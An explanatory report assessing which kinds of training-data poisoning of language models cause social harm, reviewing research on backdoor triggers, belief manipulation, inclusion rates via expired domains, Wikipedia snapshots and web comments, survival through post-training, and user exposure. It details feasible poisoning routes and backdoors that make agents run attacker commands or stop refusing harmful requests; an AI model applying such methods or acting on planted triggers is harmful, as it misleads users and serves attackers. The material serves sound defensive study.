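# Which kinds of training-data poisoning of AI systems cause significant social harm

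## What training-data poisoning is and what makes it socially harmful

Training-data poisoning is the deliberate placing of false or harmful material in the data an AI model learns from, in order to change how the model behaves. An attacker can do this without breaking into any computer, because large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from text that developers gather mostly from the public web, where anyone can add material. Much of what an attacker could plant there would hardly matter. For example, a model may learn a wrong date about an obscure person, but no one may ask about it for years. Poisoning is more serious when it causes a model to give false medical advice or stop refusing to help with a weapon.

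*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006. It targeted a program that generated signatures for detecting computer worms. Attacks on spam filters followed, and later work turned to image classifiers. In 2017, an attack named BadNets added a small patch to some training images and gave them false labels, which made the classifier mislabel later images carrying the same patch.

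### How a language model learns, and where false material can enter

A language model uses a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, to predict what comes next in a text. Developers first collect text, remove duplicates and filter out some of the harmful or low-quality material. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, an algorithm runs through the text and adjusts the weights to improve the model's predictions. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The algorithm adjusts the weights to predict the next word whether or not the sentence is true, so the model can learn a false statement that recurs in the text as easily as a true one.

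Pretraining produces a base model, which can continue a text but makes a poor assistant. Post-training then teaches the model to follow instructions, be helpful and refuse harmful requests. Developers first train it on sample answers, then reward outputs that people prefer or, in mathematics and programming, outputs that pass a check. These stages use far less data than pretraining, and developers monitor it more closely.

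Outsiders can therefore reach pretraining data more easily than the data used in later stages. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, point out that anyone can edit a Wikipedia article, post on Reddit or fill a website with text. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) notes that poisoning a later stage takes access that ordinary web users lack. However, Vassilev and colleagues observe that developers sometimes collect post-training data from large numbers of people, any of whom could contribute something malicious. Pretraining is also less open than it looks. He, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Faceted Studies on Data Poisoning can Advance LLM Development*, complain that researchers often assume an attacker's text will get into the training data, even though developers filter web text heavily before they train on it.

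Companies build products on a small number of base models, so a flaw introduced by poisoning one of them can reach users who have never heard of its developer.

### Four routes to a wrong birthday

A chatbot can give a wrong birthday for four reasons, only one of which is poisoning. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of the paper's lead author, Adam Tauman Kalai, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because Kalai was born in autumn.

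Three different answers suggest a gap in the training data rather than a planted date. This is ordinary model error, often called hallucination, and it can happen without an attacker. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model trained on text with no false statements would still make errors. Birthdays are hard to predict because one person's date gives no clue to another's. For such facts, the error rate after pretraining should be at least the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If a fifth of the birthdays appear exactly once, the model should get at least a fifth of them wrong.

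Now suppose a conference programme misprints Kalai's birthday and a web crawler copies the programme into the training data. The model might then give the same wrong date every time, still without an attacker. In *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri (2025) traced a real case of false text that nobody planted. The meaningless phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" arose when scanning software merged text from two columns in papers from the 1950s. It appeared again in Iranian papers from 2017 and 2019, probably because the Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by one dot. Given snippets of the original papers, OpenAI's GPT-3 completed them with the phrase, while the older GPT-2 did not. The error persisted in GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. Snoswell and colleagues identify Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages, as the most likely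 source.

In retrieval, the system looks up web pages or documents when it answers, and the model itself does not change. A prankster could publish a page with a false birthday for Kalai today, and a chatbot with web search could repeat it tomorrow. The error disappears once the page is no longer in the search results. Scammers have already used this method to get their own phone numbers into AI search answers for people looking for a company's customer service, Gizmodo reported, citing research by the security firm Aurascape.

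In poisoning, someone plants the false birthday where crawlers will collect it, to make models trained later give that date even with web search switched off. Deleting the planted pages doesn't correct a model that has already learned from them, because the false date is stored in its weights.

News coverage tends to conflate retrieval with poisoning. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) reports that a Reddit group about poisoning AI systems had gathered 46,000 followers by August 2026, and that coordinated misinformation once led DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to state that Donald Trump had died of rabies. A search summary normally draws on pages found at the time of the search, so this is weak evidence that any model had learned the claim. The invented eye condition "bixonimania" is harder to classify. In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to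 test AI. It failed miserably*, Almira Osmanovic Thunström of the University of Gothenburg recounts describing the disease in blog posts and in openly absurd preprints (papers posted without review). Several chatbots then offered it as a diagnosis after ruling out more likely ones. Osmanovic Thunström had Common Crawl in mind, but also mentions that chatbots take in live information from the internet. Either could explain the answers, and asking the same questions with web search switched off would have helped to show which did.

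Some definitions also blur the boundary between training data and the documents a model reads while answering. OWASP's *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning*, a guide for software security practitioners, counts tampering with "embedding" data, the numerical form in which many retrieval systems store documents, as poisoning. Vassilev and colleagues distinguish control of the training data from control of the documents a model reads while answering. Their narrower usage is better for judging severity, because a tampered document and a model trained on poisoned data last for different lengths of time and need different repairs.

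### Triggered and untriggered poisoning

Some poisoning gives a model a backdoor, which is behaviour that stays hidden until a particular word or situation, called the trigger, activates it. Untriggered poisoning changes the model's ordinary answers.

Zhang and colleagues tried both on small language models they trained from scratch on text that was 0.1% poison. Three of their attacks used a trigger phrase meant to make the model produce gibberish, repeat the confidential text in its prompt or comply with a harmful request. Their "belief manipulation" attack had no trigger and used planted conversations that favoured one product over a rival or a false claim over a true one. A model poisoned this way responded to a plain geography question with the false claim that Texas is slightly smaller than California.

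Backdoors and belief manipulation expose different people to the poison. The models poisoned to produce gibberish behaved like clean ones unless they were given the trigger phrase. This makes a backdoor hard for testers to find, but also keeps the planted behaviour away from ordinary users. Belief manipulation can affect anyone who asks about the topic, including testers. In experiments, as few as 250 planted documents were enough to install a trigger, but that figure doesn't measure how many people will set it off. If only the attacker knows the phrase, the harm depends on what the attacker does with the output.

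A trigger can also be broad. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) describes attacks triggered by a concept instead of a fixed string of characters, and gives all texts that discuss political issues as one example of a poisoned set. Ordinary people would set off a trigger that broad every day, so the number of victims would be closer to that of untriggered poisoning than to that of an attack triggered by a secret password.

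Attackers can also try to make a model worse at everything. Vassilev and colleagues note that developers can usually detect this from standard performance measures. Poisoning that leaves most answers intact is therefore the greater worry.

### What attackers might alter, and who gets hurt

The main targets of such selective attacks include long-tail facts, which appear in few documents and which people seldom ask about, such as Kalai's birthday. Planted text about these facts competes with few other documents, but few people will see its effects. Attacks can also target widely used outputs, such as health advice and computer code. Many people rely on these, but the planted text must compete with a large amount of sound text. Other attacks target questions about public figures and institutions, where a false answer can harm the person or body named as well as mislead the person who asked.

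Poisoning can also target safety behaviours, such as refusing to help with a weapon, which developers train into a model to prevent harm. The poisoned data need not contain any false statements, and the resulting answers may be entirely accurate. Vassilev and colleagues list this goal separately, as "misuse enablement".

Social harm means harm to people beyond the developer, sometimes including people who never used an AI system. It can be physical injury, as when a patient follows bad medical advice, or financial loss, as when a caller gives card details to a scammer. A false accusation damages a reputation. False claims about a candidate or a policy can distort public decisions, and people who learn that a system has misled them may lose trust in it or in accurate sources that resemble it. Poisoning can also help criminals, through insecure code or instructions that a model should have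 withheld.

This definition leaves out many harms that security teams rightly care about. Retraining a poisoned model costs its developer money, and the theft of a company's confidential prompt hurts that company. Neither counts as social harm unless the damage spreads beyond the company, for example because the prompt contained customers' private details.

### Expected harm as a product

A rough formula shows how the size of the audience, its reliance on the answer and the stakes combine:

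H = p × Q × s × a × h

H is the expected harm of an attack: the average over all the ways it might turn out, including those in which it fails.

| Term | Meaning | For a planted false birthday |
|---|---|---|
| p | The chance that the poison takes hold in a model that people use | Possibly substantial, if few pages give the true date |
| Q | The number of relevant questions that people ask while the model is in use | Very small |
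| s | The share of those questions that the model answers wrongly | Possibly high |
| a | The share of wrong answers that someone acts on | Small |
| h | The average harm from one such act | A birthday card on the wrong day |

Q times s gives the number of wrong answers. Multiplying that by a gives the number of acts that follow from them, and multiplying again by h gives the total harm if the attack works. Multiplying by p, the chance that it works, gives the expected harm. Because the terms are multiplied, a value near zero in any one of them can offset large values in the others. The widest differences between attacks will usually come from Q and h, because p, s and a cannot exceed one, while Q can range from a handful to many millions and h from a moment's embarrassment to many deaths.

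The share s should count only the wrong answers that the poison adds. DeepSeek-V3 already gave three wrong dates for Kalai's birthday, so replacing them with one planted date would have made almost nobody worse off. For a backdoor, Q counts only the questions that contain the trigger. Even if Q is tiny, a safety behaviour can still be a serious target, because h could be enormous for a single successful request from the wrong person.

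"Acting" on an answer includes voting, installing a piece of code and repeating a claim to others, and h includes the damage to third parties. The formula doesn't account for how concentrated a loss is or whether anyone can undo it, so a judgement of severity has to consider both. The formula counts a total loss the same whether it is spread over a million people or falls on a hundred.

Laboratory experiments provide evidence only on p and s. Fendley and colleagues group the measures used in published attacks into six categories: the success rate, performance on clean inputs, the amount of poison needed, persistence through later training, whether the poisoned examples are correctly labeled, and how well the attack avoids detection. The success rate corresponds to s, the others relate mostly to p, and none is a measure of the number of users or the amount of harm.

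Laboratory experiments measure only part of p. Zhang and colleagues put the poison into the training data themselves, as such experiments normally do, so their results give the chance that poison works once it is there. The inclusion probability, which is the chance that an outside attacker gets text past the crawler and the filters, is also part of p. He and colleagues add that an attacker who poisons one stage has no control over the later ones, which can dilute or overwrite the effect. Evidence for the remaining terms has to come from elsewhere: Q from records of what people ask, a from studies of how they use the answers, and h from the field the answer concerns, such as medicine, finance or crime.

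## Whether planted text reaches a model and changes it

In the formula for expected harm, p is the product of three probabilities: that the planted text gets into the training data, that the model learns the intended behaviour from it, and that the behaviour persists after post-training. Researchers have measured each probability, but mostly in separate experiments with different models and planted behaviours, so an assessor can't simply multiply the published figures.

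### How many planted documents it takes

Researchers used to measure the strength of a pretraining attack by the share of the training data that the attacker controlled. Larger models seemed safer by that measure because developers train them on more text, so an attacker would have to plant more to control the same share. To control 0.1% of a trillion tokens (the word fragments in which a model processes text), an attacker would have to plant a billion tokens.

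Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether an attack's success depends on the poisoned share of the training data. They trained models from scratch at four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (weights), on between 6 billion and 260 billion tokens, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents mixed in. They trained 72 models in total, varying the amount of clean text and running each set-up three times.

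The poison was meant to make a model write normally until a trigger appeared in the prompt, and then produce gibberish. Souly and colleagues measured the gibberish by perplexity, which is high for text that is hard to predict, such as random tokens. They compared each model's output on 300 test prompts with and without the trigger, and counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 it succeeded at every model size and raised perplexity by more than 200.

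Those 250 documents were 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The attack worked about as well on both, even though the share was about twenty times smaller for the largest. Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn more from each example, which would offset the dilution. The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share when the poison taught models to switch from English to German, and when it was added during fine-tuning (further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset) to stop models from refusing requests.

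This is strong evidence about a simple backdoor at the end of pretraining. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor would survive realistic post-training, and they say they did not demonstrate a successful end-to-end attack. They also leave open whether more complex behaviours need more documents. The AI company Anthropic, which took part in the research, calls the planted behaviours "low-stakes" in its summary and adds that earlier work had found it harder to plant insecure code or bypass safety guardrails. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) likewise argues that the result makes poisoning more plausible but doesn't prove that 250 documents could teach a frontier model a complex scheme for stealing data.

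Gibberish is probably easy to learn, since any random string will do. False beliefs seem to take more documents. *Believe It or Not* (2025) reports that models fine-tuned on synthetic documents presenting a false fact as true typically began to adopt it after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or roughly 1 to 5 million tokens. Less plausible facts took more. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) tested 40 false facts on Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba. The model showed the false belief 8% of the time with one document per fact, 28% with 100 and 32% with 500, so most of the gain had come by the hundredth document.

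Both experiments altered models that had already been pretrained, so their numbers don't apply directly to planted web pages. But they show that 250 is not a general threshold, especially for well-documented facts.

Counting poisoned examples can also make an attack look weaker than it is. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 5,000 lists of numbers. A copy of the same model had written the lists under an instruction to answer only in German, and every request for a list included the name Michael. The lists contained no German, and the fine-tuned model never answered in German. After Clarke and colleagues added 100,000 clean lists, written without the German instruction in response to requests with other names or no name, the model answered in German on 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and on none of the others.

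Their explanation is that in the poisoned examples the name always appears with the number task, so the model can't learn from them which of the two goes with German. The clean examples contain the task without the name, so the model can learn that German goes with the name. Training on twenty times as many poisoned examples and no clean ones produced German at most 4% of the time. The effect depended on clean data that closely resembled the poisoned examples, and unrelated data weakened it, so it may matter less in pretraining. In fine-tuning, though, an auditor who tests a suspicious dataset on its own could pass it as harmless.

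### Getting the documents into the training data

All of these researchers put the poison into the data themselves. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) was the first to show that an outsider could poison datasets of that size. One of the two weaknesses it found is that publishers distribute some large image datasets as lists of web addresses, from which each user downloads the images. When a domain on the list expires, anyone can buy it and serve different images. For $60, Carlini and colleagues could have bought enough domains to control 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two collections of several hundred million captioned images. They bought a few of the expired domains, served nothing harmful from them, and logged the requests. More than 800 downloads of the datasets included requests to domains that an attacker could have owned.

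The other weakness was in the snapshots of its articles that Wikipedia periodically publishes for reuse. Editors usually revert vandalism within minutes, but if a snapshot is taken before they do, the false text stays in that snapshot permanently. Zhang and colleagues cite an estimate from this work that an attacker could alter at least 6.5% of English Wikipedia. Wikipedia supplied 4.3% of the pretraining data for OLMo, an open model, so tampering with Wikipedia alone could have poisoned up to about 0.27% of that data.

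Carlini and colleagues checked two of the datasets and found no signs that anyone had exploited their expired domains. After they warned the maintainers of all ten datasets they studied, six adopted integrity checks, which let a user confirm that a downloaded file matches the original. Three datasets released later still lacked them.

But named datasets and Wikipedia make up only a small part of language models' training data. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, studied ordinary websites, where an outsider can add text through the comment section. They estimated how likely a planted comment was to end up in training data by following it through each stage of data preparation. To avoid harming real sites, they worked on saved copies of pages from Common Crawl and replaced existing comments with planted questions and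 answers averaging 37.5 words.

Of 181,857 pages, 3.4% had comments. The software that converts web pages to plain text kept 71.9% of the planted comments. The filters for Dolma 3, the dataset used to train OLMo 3, then kept 5.5% of the pages.

| Stage | Share that passes | Share of all pages left |
|---|---|---|
| The page has comments | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| The planted comment survives text extraction | 71.9% | 2.4% |
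| The page passes rules on length, repetition and the like | 28.8% | 0.70% |
| The page passes the English-language filter | 40.4% | 0.28% |
| The page passes the quality filter | 47.1% | 0.13% |

With the three filters combined into one figure, the inclusion probability is

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or about 0.13%.

To get 250 planted documents into the final data, an attacker has to try 250 divided by this probability (0.0013), or roughly 190,000 pages. Most of those pages have no comment section, so the attacker would post only about 6,500 comments. Graf and colleagues consider this feasible with automated posting. They also point out that 0.13% of Common Crawl's documents is more than all of Wikipedia, which makes up 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3.

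The true number of pages could be several times higher. In a wider count by Graf and colleagues, only about 23% of pages with comments accepted them without an account. An attacker limited to those pages would need to try more than 800,000 pages. Spam protection, which doesn't show up in a saved page, would raise the figure further. The estimate also uses a single open set of filters, and commercial developers may crawl and filter differently.

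The 190,000 pages are also not an estimate of how many pages it would take to repeat the experiment by Souly and colleagues. Their poisoned documents averaged about 1,680 tokens each and contained long runs of gibberish, while the planted comments were each a few dozen words of fluent English. Two hundred and fifty such comments total fewer than 10,000 words, compared with 420,000 tokens in that experiment, and nobody has shown that so little text would install a backdoor.

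### Text that gets lost on the way

If an attacker buys advertisements on thousands of sites, the inclusion probability of their text is close to zero for a crawler that collects page text, however much they spend. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots in Common Crawl and found no text advertisements. About 93% of the slots were empty placeholders, which a visitor's browser fills only when the page loads. When they opened 10,000 pages in a full browser, most of the advertisements appeared, but inside frames whose contents stay separate from the text of the page. A few slots did contain text, but none of it was written by an advertiser.

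Whether planted text reaches a model depends on the kind of text as well as the route. Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training on them. Graf and colleagues tested this on the four kinds of poison from the earlier study by Zhang and colleagues, using OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to paraphrase each page paragraph by paragraph. Gibberish survived in 1.2% of documents, repeated prompts in 1.0%, and claims that one company's product was better than another's in 65.3%. The harmful answers meant to undo a model's refusals survived in 70% of documents, but their trigger survived in only 6.7%, so a model could no longer learn to connect the two from most of these documents.

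Rewriting therefore hinders an attacker who plants gibberish much more than one who plants biased claims. If a developer rewrote every page, an attacker would have to try about 290,000 pages to get 250 biased claims into the data. For gibberish, the number would be around 16 million, even on the generous assumption that gibberish gets past the earlier filters as easily as fluent English. The best-known experiment used gibberish, which is thus among the easiest kinds of poison to remove. A false claim in plain prose is harder to remove because it looks much like any other sentence.

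Graf and colleagues had another model, GPT-4.1, revise the planted comments further over several rounds using feedback from the filters, but the comments did not survive significantly more often. The filters judge whole pages, so whether a comment survives probably depends mostly on the page around it.

### Whether the effect survives post-training

Zhang and colleagues compared how well their four planted behaviours persisted through the same post-training. They trained models of 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, and added no poison in later stages. The 100 million poisoned tokens were more than 200 times as many as in the 250 documents used by Souly and colleagues.

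| Planted behaviour | Result after post-training, in Zhang and colleagues | Documents that keep it after rewriting, in Graf and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Gibberish after a trigger (denial of service) | Gibberish on up to 100% of prompts with the trigger | 1.2% |
| Repeating the confidential prompt after a trigger (context extraction) | In models above 1 billion parameters, more text leaked than hand-written attacks got from clean models | 1.0% |
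| Complying with harmful requests after a trigger (jailbreaking) | No consistent rise in unsafe answers | 6.7% (trigger intact) |
| Preferring a product or a false fact, with no trigger (belief manipulation) | Consistent shift towards the planted answer | 65.3% (product claims) |

The belief tests covered 50 pairs of rival products, such as HP and Epson printers, and 50 factual comparisons in which the planted answer was always wrong, such as that Mont Blanc is higher than Mount Everest. For each pair, Zhang and colleagues wrote 50 questions, planted 40 with biased answers, and kept the other ten for testing. They counted the attack as successful when the model gave the planted answer a higher probability than the opposite one. Poisoned models favoured the planted answer more often than clean models did, for both products and facts.

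This measure shows a shift in the model's preferences. It doesn't show how often a user would read the false statement, because a chatbot may hedge or never compare the two products. The test questions also closely resembled the planted ones, so someone who asks for a good printer without naming either brand may get an unaffected answer.

The gibberish attack was the only one that Zhang and colleagues repeated with less poison. It still persisted when poison made up 0.001% of the data, or about a million tokens. That is within a factor of three of the amount Souly and colleagues needed, so the two studies roughly agree on gibberish attacks. Neither study shows how little text would shift a belief during pretraining.

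Jailbreaking failed. After post-training, the trigger still changed the models' output, but often into incoherent text, and a safety classifier detected no consistent increase in unsafe answers. Zhang and colleagues conclude that ordinary safety training overwrote the backdoor. They also suspect that their models, which had received only about 5% of OLMo's full pretraining, were too weak to write a coherent harmful answer when triggered. If so, a more capable model might learn the behaviour. The failure is therefore poor evidence that large commercial models are safe from this attack. Evan Hubinger and colleagues had earlier found that safety training did not remove backdoors, but they had planted theirs by fine-tuning, after pretraining.

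Later experiments conflict on whether larger models are more vulnerable. Graf and colleagues planted preferences for one of two rivals (Citroen over Renault, Boeing over Airbus, Pfizer over Moderna) in models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters. With 0.1% poison, the largest model preferred the planted favourite in 71.5% of tests before instruction tuning, compared with 52.5% for a clean model. After clean instruction tuning, the figures were 54.0% and 51.3%, so the gap shrank from 19 percentage points to less than three. In the smallest model, it shrank from 18.6 points to 7.4, so about 40% of the effect remained, compared with less than 15% in the largest. The effect in the largest model disappeared when the planted text had no question-and-answer labels, which made it read more like an ordinary comment. The experiments covered only three pairs of rivals, so differences of two or three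 points may be noise, but instruction tuning clearly removed most of the effect.

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, by contrast, the effect grew with model size. The researchers planted a backdoor that made an AI agent, a model that can operate a computer, run an attacker's command when it saw the trigger. After clean post-training, on 13.1% of prompts, the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, ran the command at least once in 32 attempts. The figure was 51.9% at 1.7 billion parameters and 92.7% at 4 billion. Behaviour more dangerous than gibberish can survive post-training, at least when 0.1% of the data is poison.

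With far less poison, the backdoor barely worked. In a single run using a different, rarer trigger, 2,500 documents led the 4-billion-parameter agent to run the command on 1.4% of prompts, again with 32 attempts at each. The 250-document result used a tenth as many documents but a similar number of tokens. A 1.4% rate could still matter if the agent encountered the trigger often enough.

The results may differ because clean post-training rarely contains the trigger, and so has little chance to correct a backdoor, but contains many ordinary questions like those about cars and vaccines. That explanation doesn't fit Zhang and colleagues' finding that untriggered beliefs persisted while a triggered jailbreak did not. The amount and content of post-training probably matter too, and the studies used different mixtures. An assessor shouldn't assume that a larger model is safer or more vulnerable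 without evidence about the particular behaviour.

Neither of these 2026 studies tested a model larger than 13 billion parameters, the largest size that Souly and colleagues tested. Frontier models are far larger, and *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* says that confirming its results at that scale was beyond its budget. Developers also increasingly add a stage between pretraining and post-training that gives extra weight to high-quality text, and its effect on planted behaviour is unknown. Further pretraining on clean text can weaken a backdoor, as slowly happened to the German-switching backdoor in a model that Souly and colleagues trained.

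### Two errors in assessing an attack

A low document count doesn't show that an attack is harmful. Gibberish after a string that ordinary people never type would hurt almost nobody, however easily an attacker can install it. A false belief about a drug might take thousands of documents to plant and still be much more serious. The count isn't a reliable guide to difficulty either, because documents vary so much in length. Anthropic argues that the number of documents was never the main obstacle for attackers, because getting text included is harder, and someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could simply make that page longer.

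Assessors can also overestimate poisoning by assuming that planted text always reaches the training data. Suppose a company posts 250 comments praising its own product, all on pages that accept comments. At the rates Graf and colleagues measured, about ten of them (250 × 0.719 × 0.055) would reach the training data, so an investigator who assumed that the model learned from all 250 would overstate the amount of poison by a factor of about 25. If the company bought 250 advertisements instead, probably none would reach the training data. An edit captured in a Wikipedia snapshot still has to pass whatever filtering the developer applies.

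## How many people meet an altered answer and what they do with it

Once planted text has changed a model, the harm depends on how many people ask the affected questions and what they do with the answers. Exposure is the number of answers to real users that show the planted behaviour, or Q times s in the formula for expected harm. AI companies publish enough about their users for a rough estimate of Q. There is much less evidence on the share of wrong answers that someone acts on (a), and most of it comes from experiments that did not study poisoning.

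### What people ask chatbots

ChatGPT probably has the largest audience of any chatbot. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) reports that people sent 2.6 billion messages a day on its plans for individuals in June 2025, and that it had 700 million weekly users in July. More than a billion people were using it by August 2026, according to *From asking to doing* (OpenAI, 2026).

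Chatterji and colleagues took one message from each of about 1.1 million conversations and had a language model sort the messages by topic, so that nobody had to read them. By mid-2025, practical guidance made up about 29% of messages, and writing and information-seeking about 24% each. OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) reports that more than 5% of messages worldwide are about health, and that over 40 million people ask about it each day. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) covers Claude, including Cowork, a product for longer tasks.

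| Topic | Share of use | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Health | More than 5% | ChatGPT messages, reported in January 2026 |
| News | Part of information-seeking (24%) | ChatGPT messages, mid-2025 |
| Tutoring and teaching | 10.2% | ChatGPT messages, May 2024 to June 2025 |
| How-to advice | 8.5% | ChatGPT messages, May 2024 to June 2025 |
| Computer programming | 4.2% | ChatGPT messages, May 2024 to June 2025 |
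| Relationships and personal reflection | 1.9% | ChatGPT messages, May 2024 to June 2025 |
| Images and other media | 7.8% | ChatGPT messages, April to June 2026 |
| Code and technical work | About a sixth | Claude chat and Cowork conversations, 2026 |

These numbers are rough. OpenAI says people send billions of messages about health each week, but a 5% share of the 18 billion weekly messages in July 2025 would be only 900 million. Use had grown more than fivefold in the year before that, so health messages could have reached billions a week by January 2026.

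No attack would alter every answer about health. Suppose one health message in a million asks whether it is safe to combine two particular medicines. At the June 2025 volume, ChatGPT would get about 130 such questions a day, or 48,000 a year. If poisoning made a tenth of the answers wrong, people would receive about 4,800 wrong answers a year. Both fractions are invented, and an assessor would need evidence about the particular question to replace them. The companies have records that could provide this evidence, but most of what they publish is sorted by broad topic.

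Many chatbot tasks give a planted claim little chance to appear. In about two-thirds of the writing messages, users asked ChatGPT to edit, translate or summarise text they had supplied, and a false claim about a medicine will rarely surface when a model is correcting an email. Planted text also has less opportunity to affect answers about current news. Anthropic found that people ask Claude for news most often at around 7 a.m., but a model can't have learned that morning's events in pretraining, so the answer has to come from retrieval. Planted text is more likely to affect the background to a story, such as what a politician did ten years ago.

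The ChatGPT figure for code is misleadingly low. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), which runs to September 2026, leaves out company accounts and the coding product Codex, and OpenAI warns that it probably underrepresents technical use. On Claude.ai, coding made up 35% of use in February 2026, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time*. The figure of a sixth in Anthropic's June report covers only conversations whose main product was code or other technical work, and it excludes the coding tool Claude Code, so the two numbers don't show that coding has halved. Message counts also leave out the people who later run the program, so an insecure function written for one user can end up on the computers of people who have never used a chatbot.

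Language also makes it uncertain how many people meet an altered answer. More than half of ChatGPT's active users mainly write in a language other than English, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026). Counting all of them as exposed to a claim planted in English assumes that the claim carries over to answers in Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic.

### How a trigger reduces exposure

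A backdoor multiplies exposure by one more fraction:

exposure = Q₀ × t × s

Q₀ is the number of questions on the topic, t is the share of them that contain the trigger, and s is the share of those that get the planted answer. If the poisoning needs no trigger, t is 1.

Suppose the false answer about the two medicines appears only when the question contains a phrase that one in a thousand people use. Even if the phrase works every time, the number of false answers falls from 4,800 a year to 48. Almost no ordinary user would type a secret random string, but the name of a large political party could appear in nearly every question about that party's policies.

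An attacker can also put the trigger in a web page or file that AI agents read as they work, so users don't have to type it. Exposure then depends on how many agents open that page or file.

The more users receive a false answer, the more likely it is that someone will complain, which is a disadvantage for the attacker. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, recall that Amazon opened an inquiry in November 2020 after its assistant Alexa gave antisemitic and anti-Muslim answers drawn from misleading websites. The problem was the choice of sources, not training, but it came to light because a user heard the answer. Users can only report an answer as false if they recognise that it is, and while most people can recognise a slur, few would notice a plausible mistake about how two medicines interact.

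### One source, several developers

A planted page can affect more than one company's models, because developers collect much of their text from the same public web. The phrase "vegetative electron microscopy", which arose by accident, turned up in models from both OpenAI and Anthropic, and a deliberate falsehood could spread the same way.

The developers filter their data differently, so the text may take hold in one model and not in another. Expected exposure is the sum over the models:

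expected exposure = p₁Q₁s₁ + p₂Q₂s₂ + …

The largest product usually accounts for most of the total exposure to altered answers. Chatterji and colleagues cite an estimate that ChatGPT had more than ten times as many visitors in April 2025 as either Claude or Microsoft's Copilot. If ChatGPT and Claude visitors ask similar questions, an attack that works on ChatGPT would gain at most about a tenth more exposure by also working on Claude.

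Planted pages that several models learn from could still do more damage than that suggests, because they make it harder to check one model's answer against another's. Someone who doubts ChatGPT's answer may ask Claude the same question. If both models learned from the same planted pages, their agreement looks like confirmation, and the person becomes more likely to act on the answer. In the formula, this raises *a* more than it raises *Q*.

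### Following a false fact into a decision

Poisoning experiments usually test a model with direct questions about the altered fact, but users often don't ask about it that way. In the data from Chatterji and colleagues, users asked for information or advice in 49% of messages and asked ChatGPT to produce something, such as an email, a plan or a program, in 40%. Among work-related messages, requests to produce something rose to 56%, and nearly three-quarters of those were writing tasks. When a model writes a report, it can include a false fact that the user never asked about.

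Tian and Rizoiu tested whether a model's direct answer about a fact predicts how it handles other tasks that depend on that fact. They trained existing language models further on short statements about capital cities. The poisoned training set included 1,000 statements naming the wrong capital for each of eleven countries, such as "The capital of France is Berlin." A control set named the right capitals instead, keeping the number of statements, their positions, their wording and the training schedule the same. Any extra training can damage a model, so comparing the poisoned model with the control shows how much of the damage comes from the falsehoods.

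The models then played a guessing game that had not appeared in their training. A board, which the model doesn't see, shows the true capital, the false one and six other cities. The model answers seven yes-or-no questions, each about whether the country's capital is among four named cities. A fixed rule then picks the city that best fits the seven answers. Each city has its own pattern of correct answers, and any two patterns differ on four questions, so the rule still finds the right city if the model gets one answer wrong. The false capital beats the true one only if at least three of the four answers that separate them favour it, or if two do and it wins the tie-break. Because the rule never changes, the choice can differ only if the model's answers differ.

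| Model | False capital preferred when asked directly | False choices in the game (truthful → false training) | Correct choices in the game (truthful → false training) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 100.0% | 6.9% → 21.3% | 56.5% → 34.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100.0% | 1.6% → 5.6% | 88.7% → 85.1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 97.2% | 1.8% → 4.9% | 91.4% → 87.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 96.4% | 2.4% → 6.8% | 84.7% → 79.2% |
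| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.4% | 1.1% → 2.8% | 95.8% → 88.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 98.6% | 3.1% → 13.4% | 88.1% → 61.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6% | 0.3% → 2.7% | 99.4% → 96.1% |
| Kimi-Linear-48B | 95.8% | 2.6% → 6.4% | 84.2% → 78.9% |

When Tian and Rizoiu asked for the capital directly, the answer was the false one 95.8 to 100% of the time. In the game, training on the falsehood raised the share of false choices by only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points. An assessor who took s from the direct question would have greatly overestimated how often the falsehood changed a choice.

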